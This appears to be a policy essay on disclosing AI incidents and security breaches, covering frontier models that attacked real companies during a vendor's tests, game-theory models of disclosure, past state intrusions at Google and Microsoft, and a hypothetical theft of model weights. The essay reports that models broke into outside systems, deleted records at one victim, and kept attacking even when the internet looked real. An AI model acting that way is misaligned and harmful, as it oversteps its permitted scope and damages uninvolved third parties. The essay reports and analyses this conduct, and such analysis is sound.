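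Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta then issued a statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), in which it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the attack was similar to those "previously reported" at other companies. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, including when it had told the victims and whether it had told any federal agency.

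Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, then confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that they had suffered no damage. Google said it had not announced the incidents because they were a case of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, according to reporting by *The Verge* relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026).

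OpenAI had given nearly the opposite reason for keeping quiet about the German wiki, saying the episode was misalignment rather than a security incident. If developers can use either label to justify silence, the owners of the affected systems can't rely on either to ensure they are warned.

Google's silence probably did its competitors little harm. Irregular had already warned the affected developers, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in early August that it had cut off internet access for the models it tested. The silence did more harm to the public, because for seven weeks a single supplier's fault looked like a series of separate breakouts. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four developers losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured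 test is evidence of how developers manage suppliers. The senator's letter to Meta treated the incidents as failures of "multiple sandbox testing environments." That was true if OpenAI's breakout was included, but Anthropic's and Meta's incidents both came from Irregular.

Irregular's claim that there was only one issue is a little too simple, though. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. All three shared the open connection.

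Irregular knew which customers were affected but presumably owed them confidentiality. Mercer (2026), in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*, reported on August 7 that Irregular would not say whether more customers were affected. In its own account, online by mid-August, Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers." Google did not comment publicly until a month later. A reader in August would naturally have concluded that the list of affected customers was complete, although further down the same page Irregular wrote that only "some of the relevant parties" had needed time to finish their disclosures. Irregular could have protected Google's confidence without misleading anyone by saying that it was not free to identify every customer.

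### What Anthropic had to correct

On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment. Its first search had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

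Anthropic withdrew one of its explanations as well. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward continuing. It said that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly, and that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed.

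The July report was correct that Irregular's tests had been open to the internet, which was the most useful fact in it for other developers. Its explanation for what happened did not hold up, and a developer that relied on it might have closed the connection and seen no need to examine its model. An early warning should therefore state what happened and be much more tentative about why.

Google defended Gemini in September with a similar explanation, saying that it had thought the websites were part of the test and had acted appropriately because it stopped each time. Anthropic's research model had stopped too, but when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases. Gemini may well be different, but other developers could not judge that from Google's short statement.

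### Why a developer may still prefer silence

A developer that discloses an incident risks questions from Congress, lawsuits from the victims and unflattering comparisons, while much of the benefit goes to competitors. For example, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report on Hugging Face, and then listed four differences between the two companies' incidents, most of which favored Anthropic.

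Suppose two developers each have an incident to report. In this illustrative example, a developer loses 4 by disclosing its incident. The other developer gains 20 from the warning if it shares the weakness, which happens 40 percent of the time, so the average gain from a warning is 8. The table shows the first developer's gain.

| | Second developer discloses | Second developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
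| First developer discloses | 8 − 4 = 4 | −4 |
| First developer stays silent | 8 | 0 |

If both developers disclose, each gains 4, and if both stay silent, each gets nothing. Yet each does better by staying silent whatever the other does. If the other discloses, staying silent yields 8 instead of 4, and if the other stays silent, it yields 0 instead of −4. If each looks only to its own interest, both stay silent and end up worse off than if both had disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

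If the developers can warn each other privately, the loss from sending a warning falls to 1. When both share, each gains 7. A developer that receives a warning but sends none still gains 8, and one that sends a warning but receives none still loses 1. Private sharing makes cooperation more valuable and reduces the temptation to stay silent from 4 to 1, but doesn't remove it, because the sender still bears a loss and the recipient still gets the benefit.

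Repeated dealings can change the answer, if a developer that hides an incident stops receiving warnings once the other finds out. Let *b* be the average value of a warning, *c* the cost of sending one, *δ* the chance that the two developers will face the same choice again, and *m* the chance that a hidden incident comes to light. Sharing is then worthwhile if

*δm*(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *c*.

The left side is the future benefit a silent developer can expect to lose. If hidden incidents are always discovered, public disclosure at a cost of 4 requires at least a 50 percent chance of another round, and private sharing at a cost of 1 requires only 12.5 percent. If one hidden incident in ten is discovered, the requirements rise to about 91 and 59 percent. Developers probably expect to deal with one another again, but detection is the weak point because a developer usually can't see what its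 competitors have withheld.

A legal penalty could give developers enough reason to report incidents. If a regulator discovers one hidden incident in ten, the penalty must exceed 40 to make public disclosure worthwhile for the developer, but only 10 for private sharing. A law that requires private warnings can therefore work with lighter penalties than one that requires public announcements, provided that someone checks for hidden incidents.

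The example leaves out that OpenAI's announcement led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of a second problem of OpenAI's own. If such a discovery is also worth 20, a developer would gain more than it lost by disclosing whenever the chance of one exceeded 20 percent. OpenAI could hardly have relied on that in July. But the large developers share some suppliers, so a search by one is more likely to help the others than the example assumes.

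Disclosure is also easier for a company that doesn't go first. Meta could describe its incident as similar to earlier ones, and by September Google could have done the same in a few sentences. But by then the announcement would have been much less useful to other developers, so a company considering only how disclosure affects developers might not have made it.

### Private channels

The obvious place for developers to exchange warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. All four developers whose models attacked outsiders during Irregular's tests were already members.

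It is unclear whether they used the Forum. Anthropic's July report, OpenAI's August announcement and Irregular's account do not mention it. They describe messages between Irregular and its customers, and Anthropic used its public report to urge other developers to search their own records. The Forum's members may also have talked privately. But Irregular wrote afterward that the field needs "clearer mechanisms for coordinating across organizations," which suggests that the existing one had not worked well. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share sensitive evidence, such as transcripts, so they don't have to negotiate during an emergency.

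The US government has offered channels of its own. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for companies voluntarily reporting AI-related incidents. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Banks and hospitals already have such centers, which collect members' reports and can pass on a warning without naming the victim. Little is publicly known about how much frontier developers use the government's channels. Legal protection for sharing information has been unreliable. A 2015 law shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily.

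The newest promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. If the signers had shared alerts only with one another in July, the alerts would not have reached Google and Meta, two of the three developers that Irregular had to warn. The agreement is less than a month old, so it is too early to judge how the signers will use it.

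Kolt and colleagues proposed that a club refuse to warn members that don't contribute information. That would give developers a good reason to share, but it would also harm outsiders. If Irregular had withheld its warning from Google because Google was uncooperative, Gemini might have attacked more companies that had no part in the dispute. It would be better to fine a developer than to leave it unaware of a danger to other people.

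### Warnings for people outside the industry

Private channels reach their members, but many of the people at risk from the Irregular tests had no connection with AI development. The clearest example is the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude's package. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff technical details that would help them trace the package but did not name it in its July report, so an owner could not have used the report to check their own machine.

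Naming a victim publicly is riskier. In July, Anthropic could not reach the third organization, and a public appeal might have got its attention. But the appeal would also have told criminals about a company that a model had broken into with basic techniques, perhaps before anyone there had repaired the damage. A national cybersecurity agency or the website's hosting company could try to reach the owner first. Anthropic later said it had notified all the affected parties, so a public appeal seems to have been unnecessary.

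Other developers and testing companies need less detail, but nobody has a complete list of them. A startup that runs hacking tests on its own models, or an ordinary business that uses AI agents, may not belong to any forum or have a contract with Irregular. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic gave the industry "a helpful comparison." Those clients could not have made that comparison if the two companies had told only frontier developers.

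The private and public warnings can therefore contain different information. Within hours, developers can privately exchange logs, network settings and the methods a model used. The public warning can include the supplier's name, the dates when its tests were open to the internet, a description of what the models did there, and an address where anyone who suspects they were affected can ask for help.

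## State intrusions: Google in 2010 and a theft of frontier weights

On January 12, 2010, Google announced that an attacker in China had broken into its corporate systems and stolen some of its intellectual property. The known intruders at AI developers have mostly been hobbyists, security researchers and the developers' own models, but when the suspect is a foreign state, intelligence agencies and diplomats also have an interest in what the victim says. Google's announcement is the clearest precedent for this.

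### What Google disclosed

Google disclosed the attack about four weeks after detecting it in mid-December. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that the attackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, and that Google was notifying them and working with US authorities. The attackers apparently wanted to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They seemed to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details but not the contents of messages. Drummond called the announcement an "unusual step." Nakashima (2013), in *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data*, reported that no American company had voluntarily disclosed an intrusion from China before.

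Google disclosed the attack partly to encourage other victims to speak, but few did. The attack reportedly targeted at least 34 companies, according to Datamation's *China's Aurora Attack Was Really a Counterespionage Effort*. NDTV (2013) reported that only Intel and Adobe came forward, reluctantly and with few details. Perlroth explained in the *New York Times* in 2013 that most companies hid breaches because they feared that disclosure could hurt their share price and make them look hapless. Google had spoken largely alone in 2010, but Twitter, Facebook and Apple all announced attacks in early 2013. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told reporters that it was a good time to admit a breach, because one admission among many attracts less attention.

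Google could have provided some of the benefits that followed its announcement without telling the public. It warned the other companies directly. The day after the announcement, it began encrypting all Gmail traffic by default, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

The political effects did depend on publicity. Hillary Clinton, then the US secretary of state, publicly asked Beijing for an explanation the same day. Google had also announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. A week later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that foreign companies had to obey Chinese law and that Google was "no exception," according to CECC's *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet "Open" in Response to Google Issue* (2010). In March, Google began sending its Chinese users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong, according to China Digital Times' *Google Stops Censoring in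 China* (2010). Because Google combined the disclosure with a protest against censorship, we can't tell how much the disclosure alone would have harmed it in China.

### What Google left out

While investigating the breach, Google's engineers discovered that the hackers had also reached a database with years of information on thousands of court orders allowing law enforcement to monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive orders were classified and came from the secret court that approves surveillance of foreign spies. Former officials told Nakashima that China could have used the database to learn which of its agents the United States was watching, and then moved them out of the country or fed false information to the people watching them.

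Google told the FBI soon after it found this second breach, and the FBI's director briefed President Obama. Google did not tell the public, who learned of it from the *Washington Post* in May 2013. Google and the FBI declined to comment, so this account comes from current and former officials, most of them anonymous.

There was a good reason to leave the database out of the January announcement. The FBI wanted to know whether people under surveillance had switched to other ways of communicating, which would have suggested that China had warned them. If Google had disclosed the database breach, anyone who suspected they were in the database might have switched at once, including criminals with no connection to China, and the FBI could have learned little from watching them.

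The case for silence became much weaker when the FBI eventually concluded that the breach had not damaged national security. Google could then have published a sentence saying that the intruders had also reached records of legal requests. Perhaps the government objected, or perhaps neither side wanted to discuss it.

Telling the government also did not guarantee that Google would cooperate with the investigation. When an FBI agent who worked on Chinese espionage went to Google's headquarters, the company refused access because it had no assurances about the investigation's scope. Google argued with the FBI and the Justice Department for months over technical logs. A company that holds millions of people's email has a legitimate reason to limit what investigators can see, but officials may then have to judge the damage from evidence the company selected.

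### Microsoft's slow correction

Microsoft disclosed a state intrusion quickly in 2023, but then left a false explanation uncorrected for months. That May and June, hackers whom several sources linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge log-ins. They read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major breaches.

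On September 6, Microsoft posted what it described as the results of its investigation. It wrote that a system crash in 2021 had left the key in a data file, which the hackers had probably reached through an engineer's account. Soon afterward, Microsoft realized that it had never found a file containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material."

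The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft knew how the hackers had got the key would also tend to believe it had fixed the flaw. But Microsoft did not know how they had got it, so the same method might still have worked. By comparison, Anthropic took about six weeks to withdraw its mistaken explanation of the Irregular tests.

The Board recommended that cloud companies report suspected state intrusions to the government even when no law requires it, say what they do and don't know, and promptly correct significant errors. Microsoft had put off contacting CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, until it was surer of its facts, and CISA contacted it first. An AI developer that lost its weights to a state would also be tempted to wait for certainty, but waiting would delay help from the agencies best able to give it.

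### National-security equities

National-security equities are the government interests that publicizing a breach could help or harm, such as an intelligence operation, a criminal investigation or relations with another state. People usually cite them as a reason for silence, but publicity would serve some of them better.

A detailed announcement can show intruders how investigators detected them. The State Department detected the 2023 hackers with a custom alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," which relied on a log that few, if any, of the other victims had paid for. If the department had described the alert immediately, the hackers could have focused on customers without the log.

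Publicity can also end an investigation that works only while the intruders think they are undetected. Five days after the State Department alerted Microsoft, the US government used a legal order to get a copy of the disk from a server the hackers were renting from an American company. If the hackers had known, they would presumably have wiped the disk. British officials faced a similar choice between shutting down the compromised system and leaving it running to study the intrusion.

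This kind of secrecy stops working once the defenders do something the intruder can see. After Microsoft disabled the stolen key, the hackers tried to forge new log-ins and failed, so they must have realized that something had changed. Microsoft first announced the breach on July 11, about a week after it had finished shutting them out. By then the hackers gained very little from learning that they had been noticed.

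A third danger is that publicity can force governments to respond before anyone knows whom to blame. Google said that the attack came from China but did not say that the Chinese government had ordered it, and Villeneuve (2010), in *Google’s New Approach*, pointed out the next day that the government's role was unclear. Clinton still had to say something. The 2023 hackers were reading the email of officials who were helping to prepare the secretary of state's visit to Beijing, and he traveled there within days of the discovery. If the news had come out that week, he would have had to decide whether to cancel the trip on preliminary evidence. (There is no public sign that anyone delayed the news for his sake.)

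However, publicity reaches targets that investigators haven't identified, and it can make private warnings more believable. Some victims of the 2023 breach ignored Microsoft's notices because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his was probably fraudulent, but he changed his password anyway. The FBI eventually contacted every victim it had identified and gave each one a published government advisory and Microsoft's blog post.

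Publicity can also build support for better defenses. The Cyber Safety Review Board's review of the Microsoft breach followed a public outcry, and by the time it appeared, Microsoft had stopped charging extra for detailed security logs. The Board found that other large cloud companies had strengthened their log-in systems because of the 2009 attacks that breached Google, while Microsoft had not done enough. Researchers link the group that later stole Microsoft's key to those attacks. The Board didn't establish how much the other companies had learned from Google's announcement rather than from their own experience or private warnings.

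### The 2026 advisory on copied models

Governments sometimes go public themselves. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

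This copying, called distillation, is not weight theft, because training a model on another model's answers doesn't copy the other model's weights. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. A thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities.

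Publicity had relatively few drawbacks in this case. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already gone public in February, when Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law. Much of the evidence presumably came from the developers' own service records, so the agencies could publish it without exposing a spy. The response also required action from more companies than the agencies could easily brief in private, because the copiers had used cloud providers and resellers as well as the developers' own services. The agencies called for information-sharing among government, industry and allied countries.

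The agencies wrote that Chinese leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, which let them name the companies without accusing Beijing of running the campaign. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes the Chinese government as likely aware of it. A government can therefore publish its judgment of how far another state was involved, rather than choosing between a full accusation and silence.

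The White House had also publicly made a similar accusation in April, even though the president was due to meet Xi Jinping weeks later. TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations* reports that the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and that the Chinese embassy had denied the accusations. The US government evidently thought that publicity would put useful pressure on China. But publicity also meant that a company that read the list of disguises could see which ones had failed.

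The same agencies might not announce a theft of weights, because doing so could compromise an operation to recover them or expose the agencies' own failure. In September, they had no stolen file to recover, and the copying did not reflect especially badly on them.

### A state steals the weights

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes such a theft in detail. An American developer called OpenBrain has built a model, Agent-2, that can triple the speed of the company's research. OpenBrain considers the model too dangerous to release, and shows it to the US government in February 2027. China's leaders then order their spies to steal it. Using an insider's credentials, the spies copy the weights from about 25 servers, taking around 4 percent of the model from each. The theft takes less than two hours.

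A monitoring program detects the unusual traffic, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the president authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese developer that now has the model. But that developer has moved much of its computing to a site with no outside connections, and the attacks "fail to do serious, immediate damage." Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

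In this account, nobody tells the public about the theft. Three months later, most people still underestimate how fast AI is advancing, and America's allies know very little about OpenBrain's latest work.

Suppose something similar happened to a real developer, and the company was fairly sure that a foreign state had copied the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company could announce the theft within days, brief the government and selected defenders privately and tell the public later, or try to keep it secret permanently.

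| Audience | Announcement within days | Private briefings, then an announcement | Lasting secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief | Learns that the developer noticed, and perhaps how | Learns this later, unless a briefing leaks | May work it out from tighter security |
| Intelligence agencies | Have little time to act unobserved | Have weeks or months | Can act for as long as the secret holds |
| Other developers | Get a prompt warning with few technical details | Get a prompt warning with details | Remain exposed to the same method |
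| Hospitals, banks and software makers | Can all start preparing | A few can prepare early, the rest later | Mostly can't prepare |
| Allied governments | Hear when everyone else does | Can hear first | Hear only if the US government chooses |
| Legislators and the public | Can react at once, perhaps to mistaken facts | Can react later to better facts | Can't react unless someone talks |

How useful it is for a developer to hide its discovery from the thief depends on how the theft happened. In *AI 2027*, the spies work fast and don't try hard to stay hidden, and China's leaders expect OpenBrain to notice. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario, also describes the theft as "not subtle." After a theft like that, silence can't hide that the developer noticed, but it can still hide how much investigators know about where the copy went.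 Silence is much more useful if the thief took the weights quietly and investigators discovered it months later, because a thief who thinks nobody noticed may be careless with the copy.

Other developers need a quick warning whether or not the theft is made public, because a state that has found a way into one company will probably try it on the rest, as the hackers of 2009 did. The company can warn them privately within hours. The warning should include the method of attack, since the thief already knows it.

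Small organizations are the hardest to help in private. The government can brief a few large banks and software companies, but it can't brief every hospital without the news getting out. CISA could issue a general warning that foreign states now have better tools for finding software flaws, and urge everyone to install updates faster. This would provide some of the protection without revealing the theft. But hospital administrators receive many such warnings, and they would probably take this one more seriously if they knew the reason.

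Secrecy also keeps voters from judging their government's response. In *AI 2027*, people would have seen American and Chinese forces moving around Taiwan without knowing that a theft and a failed act of sabotage had come first. A president who retaliates for a theft the public doesn't know about exposes people to risk without telling them why.

Publicity also carries political risks. Once the theft is public, the president may feel obliged to retaliate before the agencies agree on who did it. A foreign government might give in to a private threat but refuse a public one to avoid looking weak. The developer could reduce these risks by announcing the theft without naming a suspect, though reporters would soon speculate about who was responsible.

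The effects of disclosure on potential buyers of the stolen weights and on investors matter less here. A state has little reason to sell its copy. If the developer is a listed company, the SEC's rule sets the deadline for telling investors, unless the attorney general approves a delay.

### How long a delay can pay for itself

Intelligence agencies might use a period of secrecy to neutralize the stolen copy. They could seize it from a server where the thief had stored it, corrupt it before the thief made backups, or bargain privately for its deletion. The value of delaying disclosure depends on how much secrecy improves their chance of success.

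The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that neutralizing the copy is worth 100, and that the chance of success is 5 percent if the developer announces the theft immediately and 30 percent if it stays silent. Secrecy is then worth 25, because it raises the chance by 25 percentage points. Suppose also that each month of public ignorance costs 10, because defenders don't prepare and legislators don't act. Delay can then pay for itself for at most two and a half months. In general, a delay of *t* months is worthwhile only if

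*ct* < (*p* − *p*₀)*V*,

where *V* is the value of success, *p* and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without secrecy, and *c* is the monthly cost of ignorance.

Private briefings can extend this limit. If the government quietly warns other developers, the largest banks and its allies, the monthly harm from secrecy might fall from 10 to 4, and the limit would rise to a little over six months. But each briefing makes a leak more likely. If the extra risk lowered the chance of success from 30 to 20 percent, secrecy would be worth only 15, and the limit would be three and three-quarter months. If the chance fell to 15 percent, the limit would be two and a half months, the same as without briefings. Agencies should therefore first brief the people who can prevent the most harm, and they may have to leave out others who would like to know.

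The answer changes much more if the operation has little chance of success. If secrecy raises that chance only from 5 to 7 percent, its benefit is 2, which justifies about six days of silence. The theft in *AI 2027* is closer to this case, because the stolen model ends up at a site that American hackers can do little to damage. If the agencies learned early that the copy was at such a site, they would have little reason to ask for a long delay.

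The developer should wait at most two and a half months, and it will often be better to announce the theft earlier. The chance of catching the copy is probably highest in the first days, before the thief has moved it and made backups. Suppose that, of the 25 percentage points that secrecy adds, 15 come in the first month, 7 in the second and 3 in the third. Each month of silence does harm equivalent to 10 points, so only the first is worthwhile, and the developer should announce the theft after one month. If private briefings cut the monthly harm to 4 points and did not leak, it should wait two months.

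Officials should ask what another month of silence is likely to add, but they could easily ask instead whether the whole operation is worth more than the delay so far. An agency can nearly always say it needs a little longer, and it may never be sure it has succeeded, because a thief can keep a hidden backup. Unless officials agree on a date to reconsider the decision, a one-month delay can become permanent even though nobody decided that it should.

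### Secrecy without an end date

An official could make a serious case for keeping a theft secret indefinitely. Suppose the United States learned of the theft from a source inside the foreign state's AI program. The source can report whether the state is running the model, for what purpose, and whether it is planning an attack. Only a few people there know about the theft, so any announcement would endanger the source, as much in three years as now.

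The public could do little about the theft. The state that stole the weights keeps its copy to itself, and no announcement would get them back. The government can use what the source reports to fix vulnerable systems and give general security advice. Silence also avoids a public confrontation between two nuclear powers. If each month of the source's reports brings 12 units of benefit and each month of public ignorance does 10 units of harm, the agencies should stay silent for as long as the reports keep coming.

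This argument is right about some thefts, and a law that required publication after 90 days in every case would sometimes do harm. But officials could make the same argument if there were no source, or if the source had retired years ago. The company would want to hide the failure to avoid lawsuits and a fall in its share price. The government might want to hide it too, if it had approved the company's security, ignored a warning or promised voters that American technology was safe. Each could then cite the other's agreement as evidence that secrecy was necessary.

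Disagreement between a company and the government doesn't necessarily make an intrusion public, either. Google and the FBI argued for months over the surveillance database, but the public heard nothing for more than three years.

Ordinary transparency laws are also weak in such cases. After newspapers reported that Google had turned to the National Security Agency for help, EPIC asked the agency for records of its communications with Google. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. EPIC (2011) reported that a federal judge accepted this answer, and JURIST's *Federal appeals court rejects NSA, Google disclosure request* (2012) reported that an appeals court agreed the following year. The refusal may have been justified, but the public could not find out.

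Someone outside both the company and the agency therefore needs to review the delay. The Cyber Safety Review Board is some evidence that this can work. Its members questioned Microsoft in private and read material that the public never saw, and their questions led Microsoft to correct its account. But they had limited independence, because the Department of Homeland Security ran the Board and could dismiss them, as it did in January 2025. A reviewer whom the government can dismiss is poorly placed to object when it keeps something secret for too long.

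A judge with a security clearance would be harder to remove. The agency could be required to explain to the judge every 90 days what the secrecy still protects, what it has achieved since the last review, and which defenders have received a warning. The judge could also order a partial disclosure, so that the public might learn, for example, that a state had stolen a frontier model, but not when it happened or how anyone found out.

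Judges often defer to intelligence agencies, as they did in EPIC's case, and a judge who hears only from the agency will probably keep agreeing with it. The court that approves foreign surveillance in the United States has had a partial remedy since 2015, when it gained the power to appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue against the government. A similar lawyer could argue for telling the public about a theft. If the government has a source to protect, it should be able to persuade the judge again every three months, though two more people would have to know the secret.
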